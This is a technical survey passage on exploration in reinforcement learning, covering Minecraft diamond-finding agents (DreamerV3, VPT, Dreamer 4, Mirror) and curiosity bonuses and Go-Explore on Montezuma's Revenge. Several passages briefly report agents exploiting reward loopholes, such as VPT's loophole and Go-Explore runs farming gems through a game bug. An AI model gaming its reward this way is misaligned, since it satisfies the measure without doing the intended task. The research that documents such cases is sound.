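| Version | Mean score | Mean score of the best run | Best single episode |
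|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.8 | 5.4 | 35 |
| With extra item rewards and separate agents | 4.5 | 5.4 | 99 |
| With scripted crafting as well | 33.5 | 41.4 | 547 |

The scores of the best episodes exactly match running totals in the table of items. Plain DQN's best score of 35 means it once got as far as cobblestone. A score of 99 also includes the furnace and the stone pickaxe, and 547 includes every item except the diamond.

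The average episode was much worse. A log and planks give a score of 3, so the first two versions usually stopped around there. The difference between 3.8 and 4.5 is smaller than the spread between training runs, and the best run was no better with the extra help. Scripted crafting raised the mean substantially, to 33.5, but the agent may not have typically reached cobblestone. Because the rewards double, an agent that made an iron pickaxe in 6% of episodes and got nothing in the rest would also average about 33.

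These results show that an agent can get stuck near the beginning even with a reward for every item. A reward for a wooden pickaxe doesn't help an agent that never happens to carry out the steps to make one. The script removes that problem, so the remaining agents only have to learn to find and mine things. Because plain DQN already had a reward for every item, the results don't measure how much milestone rewards help compared with having none.

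### DreamerV3: every agent finds a diamond

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without recordings of human play. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next, what reward it will get and whether the episode will end. The agent practises inside these predictions, playing out 15 imagined steps (less than a second of game time) from a situation it has been in before. It then adds the estimated value of the final state to the predicted rewards and uses the result to update its policy.

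The program stores its experience and trains on each real step about 32 times on average. This probably matters a great deal when rewards are rare, because the agent can learn from one lucky episode many times. The PPO agent that Hafner and colleagues use for comparison trains on each batch of experience three times and then discards it.

Two other details of DreamerV3 address problems from the previous section. Its predicted rewards and values all start at zero, so arbitrary initial predictions don't mislead it before it finds a reward. It also divides returns by max(1, S), where S is the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which scales large returns down but never scales small ones up. Hafner and colleagues explain that the common practice of dividing by the standard deviation can make a policy too predictable to explore when rewards are sparse.

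For Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues used MineRL's twelve items but gave a reward of 1 for each, instead of rewards that double. They also subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health the agent lost and added 0.01 for each it regained. They did not check whether this helped. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

In the first version, 24 of 40 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. The first diamond came after 29 million steps, and the 40 agents found diamonds in 50 episodes in total. Hafner and colleagues then revised the program, and in the version *Nature* published in 2025, all ten agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. They also trained three well-known algorithms on the same rewards, and none of those agents found a diamond.

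| Algorithm | Average return after 100 million steps | Agents that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | 100% |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | 0% |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | 0% |
| PPO | 5.1 | 0% |

The 100% is the share of agents that found a diamond at least once during training. At the end of training, DreamerV3 found one in 0.4% of episodes. Its lead in average return is also smaller than its lead in the last column, because each item earns a reward and even PPO gets about five of the twelve.

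The environment was easier than the ordinary game. Blocks broke faster, which removed most of the exploration problem that Yuan and colleagues found in cutting trees, where the agent has to keep attacking the same block. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging ingredients around a menu, and the program held the jump key for a fifth of a second so jumps would work.

Another change fixed a fault in the original environment, which ended the episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore. The agent often hadn't picked up the diamond by then, so it never got the final reward in many successful episodes.

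### What a distant diamond is worth

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997. People who know the game take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. A reward of 1 that far away is worth

0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ = e^(24,000 × ln 0.997) ≈ e^(−72.1) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

at the first step. Making the diamond worth 1,024, as MineRL does, raises this to 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The critic's ordinary errors are larger than that by more than twenty orders of magnitude, so for an agent that has just started, a diamond at the end of the episode might as well not exist.

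Discounting halves the value of a reward every 231 steps, or 11.5 seconds of play. A reward of 1 is worth 0.05 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after 3,000. The discount factor would have to be about 0.99997 for a diamond 24,000 steps away to keep half its value. The agent would then have to divide the credit for one success among 24,000 actions, most of which had nothing to do with it.

Rewarding each item along the way leaves fewer actions between rewards. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found that skilled players typically had a crafting table after 970 actions, wooden tools after 1,390 and stone tools after 2,790. From the crafting table, a reward for the wooden pickaxe is about 420 actions away and worth 0.28 after discounting. These times are for the normal game, and the gaps are shorter in DreamerV3's version, where blocks break quickly and crafting takes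 one action.

The last gap between rewards is still long, because an agent with an iron pickaxe has to dig down and search for a diamond, which often takes several minutes. The agent can learn this stretch from the end backwards, since a diamond 200 steps away is worth 0.55, but only after it has found a few diamonds. The rewards for earlier items get it to the right depth with the right tool often enough to find those first few.

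### Is this a sparse reward?

Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 learned to get diamonds from sparse rewards, but others describe the same reward scheme differently. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call DreamerV3's reward hand-designed in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, and *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) lists MineRL's score as a "shaped milestone reward".

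The reward can be called sparse because the agent rarely receives any. Apart from the small terms for health, an episode of 36,000 steps contains at most twelve rewards, or one for every 3,000 steps. The agent gets no reward for moving closer to a tree or to iron. Only the first log and the first piece of cobblestone earn a reward, so the agent has to learn for itself that it needs several of each. Three good algorithms with the same rewards never found a diamond.

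The task is to get a diamond, and the other eleven rewards are there to help. Guss and colleagues explain that the agent also gets rewards for milestones because the task is so difficult. Whoever wrote the list of milestones had to know the route in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar game, where nobody knew that reaching the goal required a furnace, would not have such a list.

Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about how often rewards come and the other is about where they come from. The second matters more for whether an agent can find its way to a distant goal without help. Hafner and colleagues showed that DreamerV3 can get from each milestone to the next without human data, but not that it can find a diamond when only the diamond earns a reward. The discounting calculation suggests that it would fail in that case.

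The milestone rewards also lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, although they nearly have its form. Let Φ be the total reward for the items the agent has obtained so far. Without discounting, the milestone reward equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But the theorem requires Φ to be zero when the episode ends, so a final penalty would have to cancel all the milestone rewards, and MineRL has no such penalty.

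Rewarding every item on the way to a diamond can change which policy is best, depending on the size of the rewards. For example, one policy might make an iron pickaxe in every episode but never find a diamond, while a riskier one finds a diamond in half its episodes and gets no further than a wooden pickaxe in the rest.

| Reward scheme | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond only, worth 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
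| 1 for each item | 11 | 8.5 |
| MineRL's rewards | 547 | 795 |

Giving 1 for each item favours the policy that never completes the task, while MineRL's rewards favour the one that does, because the diamond is worth more than all the earlier items combined. The example is extreme, and nothing suggests that DreamerV3 ran into this problem. But although the simpler scheme makes the return easier to read, it also makes it match the goal less closely.

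### Learning the route from human video

Millions of people have played Minecraft, and many have posted recordings. An agent that could learn from these videos might not need someone to set a reward for each item on the way to a diamond. But the videos show only the screen, not which keys the player pressed.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, solved this by training a network to infer which keys players pressed. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keyboards and mice, and trained the network, called an inverse dynamics model, on 1,962 hours of this play. It infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the outcome is already visible. For example, if a plank appears in the inventory, the player must have crafted it. The model got 90.6% of key presses right.

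They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video from the web, and trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. The policy, with half a billion parameters, learned to cut trees and sometimes to make a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on videos of players starting a new game raised the number of tables by a factor of 2.5.

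These agents play with the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person. Collecting one log while facing a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that attacks half the time succeeds with probability (½)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. To craft something, the agent must open a menu and drag items to the right squares.

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train agents for a harder goal, obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. OpenAI says the agents were rewarded for each item in the sequence to make the task tractable. Later items earn more, and items needed in bulk earn less apiece. The team trained agents from three starting points for about 1.3 million episodes each, or 194,000 hours of play.

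| Starting point | Furthest progress | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves | Almost none |
| Policy trained on web video | Iron ore and furnaces | 13 |
| The same, after further training on early-game video | Diamond pickaxe | 25 |

The random network's failure is the best evidence that milestone rewards are not enough by themselves. This agent had a reward for every item and far more practice than DreamerV3, but never learned to collect logs reliably. PPO, an algorithm similar to the one Baker and colleagues used, averaged about five items in DreamerV3's environment, most likely because blocks break faster there and crafting takes a single action. A milestone reward helps only if the agent can reach the first milestone by chance, which it can't do with keyboard and mouse controls.

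The agent with both kinds of video training made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, got a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players trying for a diamond pickaxe managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. People often mistake the 2.5% for VPT's diamond rate, including in the first version of the DreamerV3 paper. Earlier programs had got diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, always with simplified controls.

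### Keeping skills until they pay off

Reinforcement learning can destroy what the agent learned from video. The web videos include people smelting iron, so the policy may have learned something about using furnaces. But the agent gets no reward for smelting until it has made a furnace and found ore. In the meantime, every update makes rewarded actions such as cutting wood more likely, and changes the same network that stores the unused skills.

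Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For action probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The agent can still change its behaviour where the rewards justify it. Where no reward is at stake, the penalty holds the policy near what human players do, and so keeps the skill available for later.

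When Baker and colleagues left the penalty out, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and never made wooden pickaxes regularly. Human video thus makes the first rewards reachable and, with the penalty, keeps the agent trying sensible actions that have not yet been rewarded. An entropy bonus also keeps behaviour varied, but it favours all actions equally, so it would push the agent towards random key presses.

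Pretraining doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting its rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a loophole in VPT's training. The agent got an immediate reward for using it but could then no longer get more complex items, so its overall score for the episode was much lower.

### Diamonds without touching the game

VPT succeeded after 194,000 hours of practice, which is feasible in a game but not with a robot that could break something. In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on recordings alone. It learned from the 2,541 hours of contractor play that Baker and colleagues released, and didn't play the real game until its final test.

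Training has three stages. First, a world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions. Next, the program learns to copy human actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace. The reward is 1 when the events in the recording show that the task was completed, and 0 otherwise. Finally, the policy trains inside the world model to increase the predicted reward. A penalty keeps it near the copied behaviour, much as in VPT. The penalty is even more justified here, because a policy that reaches situations the recordings don't cover could learn from false predictions.

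In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29.0% and got a diamond in 0.7% (seven episodes). VPT's policy without reinforcement learning never made a wooden pickaxe in the same test.

The comparison between versions of the program is more informative than the seven diamonds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each version got the item. "Told the current task" means that a fixed program gives the agent each task in turn, from "mine ten logs" to "mine a diamond".

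| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from scratch | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying from scratch, told the current task | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Copying with the world model | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Copying with the world model, told the current task | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus practice in the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Telling the agent the current task raised the rate for stone pickaxes from 8.8% to 53.8%, without any reinforcement learning. The list of items is the same kind of knowledge that MineRL puts into its rewards, and it is just as useful as a list of instructions. Practice in the world model added little to the rates for items up to the stone pickaxe, but it nearly doubled the rate for iron pickaxes and accounts for all the diamonds.

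### An iron pickaxe without rewards

In October 2026 Ryu and colleagues at MIT presented Mirror, a program that uses no rewards. A video model with 14 billion parameters, called the planner, takes the agent's observations so far as input and generates the next few frames as a skilled player would produce them. A second network infers which action would lead from the current frame to the planned one, and the agent carries out that action.

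The second network can start untrained. At first its predictions are wrong, so the agent does something other than what the planner showed. But the agent still learns what that action does, and the network trains on the result. The planner then makes a new plan from wherever the agent ends up.

Random noise in the actions helps the agent get past steps it hasn't mastered. If it is standing at a tree and doesn't know how to cut it, the planner keeps showing the tree being cut, and the agent stays there until the noise happens to produce the right action. An ordinary agent that explores at random would have to find its way back to the tree for each new attempt.

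After 140 hours of practice, or 10 million steps, Mirror's success rate was 72.7% for the stone pickaxe and 15.6% for the iron pickaxe. After the same amount of practice, DreamerV3's rate for the iron pickaxe was 1.7%, even though it had rewards, faster mining and simpler crafting. Mirror's episodes were twice as long and continued after a death, but Ryu and colleagues report that it kept a large lead under DreamerV3's rules. Mirror has not yet found a diamond this way.

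They also tested a version that learned actions from about 3,000 hours of labelled human play and did not practise in the game. It got a diamond in seven of 128 episodes (5.5%). Dreamer 4 got seven in 1,000 episodes, and the difference in rates is too large to be chance. Ryu and colleagues take this as support for planning video separately from choosing actions. That may be right, but their planner is seven times the size of Dreamer 4 and began as a general video model trained on far more than Minecraft, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

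All the programs that found diamonds, and the version of Mirror that didn't, use the list of items somewhere.

| Program | Human play | Practice in the game | Where the list of items comes in | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Rewards | 0.4% |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 without | 194,000 hours | Rewards | Almost 20% |
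| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours with actions | None | Rewards and instructions | 0.7% |
| Mirror, trained on human actions | 3,000 hours with actions | None | Instructions | 5.5% |
| Mirror, self-taught | 2,900 hours without actions | 140 hours | Instructions | None |

The diamond rates are not directly comparable, because episodes last 10 minutes for VPT, up to 30 for DreamerV3 and 60 for the others, and only DreamerV3 has the easier controls. In Mirror, a simple program checks the agent's inventory and sets the planner's next target item. Ryu and colleagues say that without this program, their agent could not have covered the full hour the task can take.

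The planner probably holds the self-taught version back. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with frames from one of VPT's trained policies playing ahead in a copy of the game, the agent found its first diamonds after about 80 hours. That policy had learned from item rewards, so this experiment tests how well Mirror can follow a good guide but doesn't test whether it can do without rewards.

Tasks without countable steps are a better test of that. In one task from Ryu and colleagues, the agent must make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it from a good spot, and no list of items captures what makes a waterfall beautiful. After five hours of practice guided by a planner trained on human examples, Mirror succeeded in 36% of attempts. The other learned agents in the study never succeeded. On two longer tasks, penning animals and building a house in the style of a village, Mirror failed every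 time.

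## Curiosity bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

The Minecraft programs that found diamonds all relied on a list of items written in advance. A curiosity bonus needs no such list, because the agent earns it by reaching anything unfamiliar. Researchers developed the best-known bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary agents used to score almost nothing.

### The first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms, 24 of them on the first level. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists the steps needed to leave the first room: climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key, then go back and open one of two doors. The key is worth 100 points and opening a door is worth 300. The player scores nothing before picking up the key and loses a life by touching the creature.

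According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Atari agents usually act on every fourth frame, so a standard training run of 200 million frames (39 days of play) contains 50 million steps. If "a few" means three, a random agent would pick up the key about 170 times in that run and leave the room about 17 times.

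DQN finds rewards in Montezuma's Revenge too rarely to learn much from them, and it acts less randomly as training goes on. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, DQN averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames. Some later algorithms reliably reach about 2,500 points without any exploration bonus.

### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. Bellemare and colleagues used

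bonus = β / √(N + 0.01), with β = 0.05,

where N is the number of earlier visits to the state. The table applies this formula to the small maze, at two points in training.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier visits, early in training | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Bonus for entering | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.5000 |
| Earlier visits, 500 trips later | 900 | 600 | 525 | 500 |
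| Bonus for entering | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

At first, the agent wanders near its start and never reaches cell 4. The curiosity bonus for entering cell 3 is twice the bonus for entering cell 2 and four times the bonus for entering cell 1, so moving east now has a higher advantage than moving west. With the task reward alone, every advantage was zero.

The agent has never been to cell 4, so it can't have learned about the 0.5 bonus there. It learns to go to cell 3, the farthest cell it has visited, and eventually a random move takes it to cell 4. The first visit to cell 4 earns 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. The second visit earns 0.05, and the 101st earns 0.005.

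After 500 more trips along the corridor, the four bonuses are tiny and almost equal, so they no longer draw the agent east. Walking from cell 1 to cell 4 now earns a total bonus of 0.0064, which hardly matters next to the goal reward of 1. This is the main difference from the careless bonus of 0.5 per step, which the agent could collect forever. A count bonus does distort the task early on. For example, the agent also earns 0.5 on its first visit to the alcove, which leads nowhere.

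The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations shrinks as 1/√N, which makes the bonus proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty about that state. Bellemare and colleagues also tried a bonus of 1/N on 60 Atari games, and it did worse. They suspect that it shrinks too quickly.

### Pseudo-counts: counting screens that never repeat

A game screen rarely repeats exactly, because a creature may have moved or the explorer may be standing one pixel to the left. The count of earlier visits to a screen is therefore almost always zero, and nearly every screen looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced this count with an estimate that also rises when the agent sees similar screens.

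They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N visits to this screen out of n in total, then

ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1).

Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

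N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a screen that has appeared twice in 100 frames, ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 3/101, or 0.0297, and the formula gives exactly 2. If one more observation raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A screen that barely changes the model must already be familiar, even if the agent has never seen those exact pixels.

The density model was crude, shrinking each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicting each pixel from its neighbours. Even so, after 50 million frames the agent had visited 15 rooms with the bonus, compared with two without it. With the bonus, its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

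Other choices besides the bonus also affected the score. Bellemare and colleagues mixed the actual returns of whole episodes into the Q-learning targets. Without this change, the agent still explored more widely, but its score soon collapsed. When they added the bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient method, the score after 200 million frames was 1,127 if the episode continued after a lost life and 143 if each life counted as a separate episode.

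### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module: errors in predicting what comes next

An agent can also try to predict the next screen and reward itself for being wrong, instead of estimating how often it has seen a screen. Predicting raw pixels works badly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose motion the agent can never predict and doesn't need to.

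Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a compressed description of the screen. A network φ turns each screen s into a list of 288 numbers, called features. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Training φ to make this guess easier should leave in the features only what the agent's actions affect, so the leaves drop out. A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is the squared prediction error,

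bonus = (η / 2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where η sets its scale. Suppose there were only two features. If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the true values are (0.8, −0.3), the squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the bonus is 0.5η. Once the agent has made the same move many times, the prediction might be (0.7, −0.2), and the bonus drops to 0.01η.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room Doom map where the only reward is 1 for finding a vest, which is up to 350 steps away by the shortest route. They found curiosity crucial when the agent started far from the vest. In Super Mario Bros., their agent crossed a good part of the first level with curiosity as its only reward. They didn't test Montezuma's Revenge.

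Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by somebody else. But the inverse model doesn't ensure this, because it only has to identify the agent's own action, which it can usually do without representing the vehicle. The creature in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge is another example of something that can affect the agent but that the agent can't control.

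### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a prediction task that has nothing to do with what happens next. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the error,

bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The output of f is arbitrary but always the same for a given screen. The second network gets better at copying that output on the kinds of screen it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. If the game is random, a network that predicts the next screen can keep making errors forever, which is known as the noisy-television problem. Copying f avoids this source of error because f is deterministic.

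f̂ could learn to copy f perfectly everywhere, which would remove the bonus from places the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training f̂ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of a second digit. Its error on new images of that digit was high after few examples and fell with more, much as a count bonus would.

Burda and colleagues combined Random Network Distillation (RND) with PPO and changed how the agent treats death. Normally an agent expects no further reward after a game over, so a curious agent would avoid a risky jump into an unknown room. They let the curiosity return continue into the next game, so dying loses the agent only the time needed to get back. The return from the game's own points still ends at game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

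Keeping two returns also allows a different discount factor for each. The factor for curiosity was 0.99, which halves the value of a bonus every 69 steps, and the factor for points was 0.999, which halves their value every 693 steps. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score.

The table gives average scores and the amount of training behind each. "Forward prediction" is a variant of RND by Burda and colleagues that differs only in predicting the random features of the next screen.

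| Agent | Frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN variant with pseudo-counts | 50 million | 2,461 |
| DQN variant with pseudo-counts | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO, no bonus | 2 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with forward prediction | 2 billion | 400 |
| PPO with RND | 2 billion | 8,152 |
| PPO with RND, 1,024 games at once | 16 billion | 10,070 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |

PPO without a bonus needed two billion frames, more than a year of continuous play, to get about as far as the agent with pseudo-counts did in 50 million. The learning algorithms differ, so this comparison is only a rough measure of a bonus's benefit. The forward-prediction agent's 400 points are exactly the reward for collecting one key and opening one door.

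The agent also explored well when Burda and colleagues hid the game's points from it, finding more than half of the first level's rooms. It was much worse at planning. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them, which it rarely did. Once it had collected every reward it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments remain rare in the agent's experience, so the bonus for them fades slowly.

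### Do bonuses help on other games?

Each new bonus tested on Montezuma's Revenge came with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training, so the apparent steady progress in published scores by 2018 may not have come from the bonuses alone. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and training it for 200 million frames on each game. The total reward was the game's points plus β times the bonus. They chose β and the other settings by performance on Montezuma's Revenge, as most researchers did.

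On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count clearly helped, each averaging close to 5,000 points, while the ICM ended only slightly above the agents without a bonus. With the same algorithm and amount of training, RND did no better than the pseudo-counts, which were two years older.

Six other Atari games are known for sparse rewards and hard exploration. On these, Taïga and colleagues found no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better than any bonus. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised the score on a few and lowered it by about as much on others, and they did not tend to help on the hard ones.

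Retuning the bonuses doesn't fix the problem. Taïga and colleagues chose new settings for RND and one of the pseudo-count methods using five easier games, because the original settings came from Montezuma's Revenge, an unusual game, and might have been to blame. Scores rose on those five games, but the bonuses still did little for most of the others. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either. The field had been choosing its methods by their score on Montezuma's Revenge, which favors methods that suit that game. A new room there looks quite different from the last one and usually means progress, which is not true of most games.

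The test was somewhat unfair to RND. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only RND's bonus formula and left out its other techniques, which were critical to its original score. That supports their suspicion that improvements credited to bonuses often had other causes, but it also means the 5,000 points understate what the full method can do.

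The effect of a bonus on the other hard games also depends on the agent. Burda and colleagues found that adding RND to PPO raised the score on Venture from 0 to 1,859 and on Private Eye from 105 to 8,666. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, A3C failed to do much better than random play on 15 games without a bonus and on 10 with one. A bonus seems to help most when the underlying algorithm can't find the reward by itself, and Rainbow could already find it on most of these games.

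### Go-Explore: remembering the frontier

None of these agents came near an expert human's score of about 34,900. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) blamed this on two faults in how agents use bonuses.

The first problem, called detachment, arises because a count bonus fades with repeated visits, which is also what makes it safe. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze, finds plenty of bonus there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds bonus, but the agent has used up the bonus on the way there, and its network has probably forgotten the route. Nothing leads the agent back, so it may never finish the west maze.

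The second fault, derailment, prevents an agent from reaching a frontier it remembers. Agents explore by taking some actions at random, even on the way to the frontier. If one action in a hundred is random and the route takes 300 steps, the agent completes it without a random action only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Many random actions do no harm, but a single one on a narrow ledge can make the agent fall.

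Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has been and how it got there, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return there without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new place to the archive. For a known place, keep the new route if it scores more, or scores the same in fewer steps.

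The program shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and counts screens that then look the same as one place. This first phase involves no neural network and no learning.

The first phase produces a fixed list of button presses, which fails if the game's timing changes even slightly. A second phase therefore trains a policy with PPO, starting it near the end of a successful route and moving the start back each time the policy masters the rest. During this phase and in the final tests, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, a standard precaution called sticky actions.

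The trained policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best previous methods. They required a large amount of gameplay, since each policy drew on routes from ten exploration runs of up to 1.2 billion frames and then trained for another 4.35 billion. The exploration runs also exposed a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level, 51 exploited it, and Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training.

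Defining a place by the explorer's position, room, level and keys instead of by a shrunken picture raised the average score to 666,474. One agent scored 18 million, far above the human record of 1.2 million. Small programs extracted this information from the screen, but people had to know that it mattered.

### Is restoring a saved game cheating?

Other agents have to replay the game to return to a distant room, and they face sticky actions throughout training. Go-Explore avoided both difficulties while exploring. Many researchers objected that it had solved an easier problem and that comparing its scores with earlier ones was therefore unfair.

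Ecoffet and colleagues replied that there are two kinds of problem. In the first, an agent has to learn in the real world, where nobody can restore a state. In the second, it can train in a simulator, and the only requirement is a policy that works reliably at the end. Most robot training already takes place in simulators, because real robots are slow and break, and they see no reason to forbid shortcuts during that training. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds, and limited their own claims to the second.

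This defends the method well, but the comparison less well. They also concede a danger in exploring without randomness. A program that can repeat a lucky sequence of actions exactly may learn to run across a busy road and never discover the footbridge, and later training will not make that route safe.

A year later, in *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) gave a more direct answer by training a policy to return to places in the archive by playing, with sticky actions on throughout and no restoring. The policy also used self-imitation to learn from its rare successes. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, an even harder game on which RND scores nothing. So the archive works without saved states. But this version used the hand-picked description of places, so the objection to that description still stands.

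The same paper compares Go-Explore's archive with a count bonus, using the same description of places for both, on a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The agent with the count bonus never found a reward, even with 50 times as much practice, because it didn't learn to grasp the object reliably. Only Go-Explore could restore earlier states, so the test doesn't show how much of its advantage came from remembering places and how much came from returning to them directly.

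### Uncertainty-guided tree search

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan separated exploring from learning more fully than earlier work had. Their search, Go-With-Uncertainty, adapts a tree-search algorithm from 1994. Their nearly random agents found routes worth 98,249 points.

In the Atari version, several groups of agents play copies of the game at once. Each agent plays for a few steps, and the program saves a checkpoint if it survives. Agents that die restart from their group's best survivor. Because points are rare, survivors often tie, and the program breaks ties by RND error. If the whole group has died, each agent goes back between 1 and 20 checkpoints, far enough to escape a fall that had already become unavoidable. Occasionally the whole group moves to its best survivor, and a group that has fallen behind in points moves to the overall leader.

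Mhammedi and Cohan use the novelty measure that Burda and colleagues introduced, but only to break ties, and no policy trains on it. Used as a reward for PPO, the measure led to 8,152 points after two billion frames, while using it as a tie-breaker led to routes worth twelve times as much after 400 million frames. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy to maximize a bonus wastes effort because the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns. Their result fits this explanation, but restoring states must account for part of the gain, and the comparison is between the score of the best route in a search and the average score of a trained policy.

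They then trained policies on the routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards, as Go-Explore does. The next table compares only trained policies, all tested with sticky actions. BYOL-Hindsight, a 2023 method designed to cope with randomness, is the strongest curiosity bonus in their comparison. They read its scores off a graph.

| Method | Restores saved states | Uses knowledge of the game | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
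|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | No | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 version | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 version | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, returning by playing | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty | Yes | No | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The new search nearly matches Go-Explore's best score on Pitfall without information about which room the explorer is in, and unlike Go-Explore it kept sticky actions on while exploring. On Pitfall, Mhammedi and Cohan helped the search slightly by switching off the game's timer and treating any loss of points as a death. Training the policies also took far more frames than the search, so the efficiency gain applies only to exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, every method in the table that scores above 15,000 either restores saved states or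 uses knowledge of the game.

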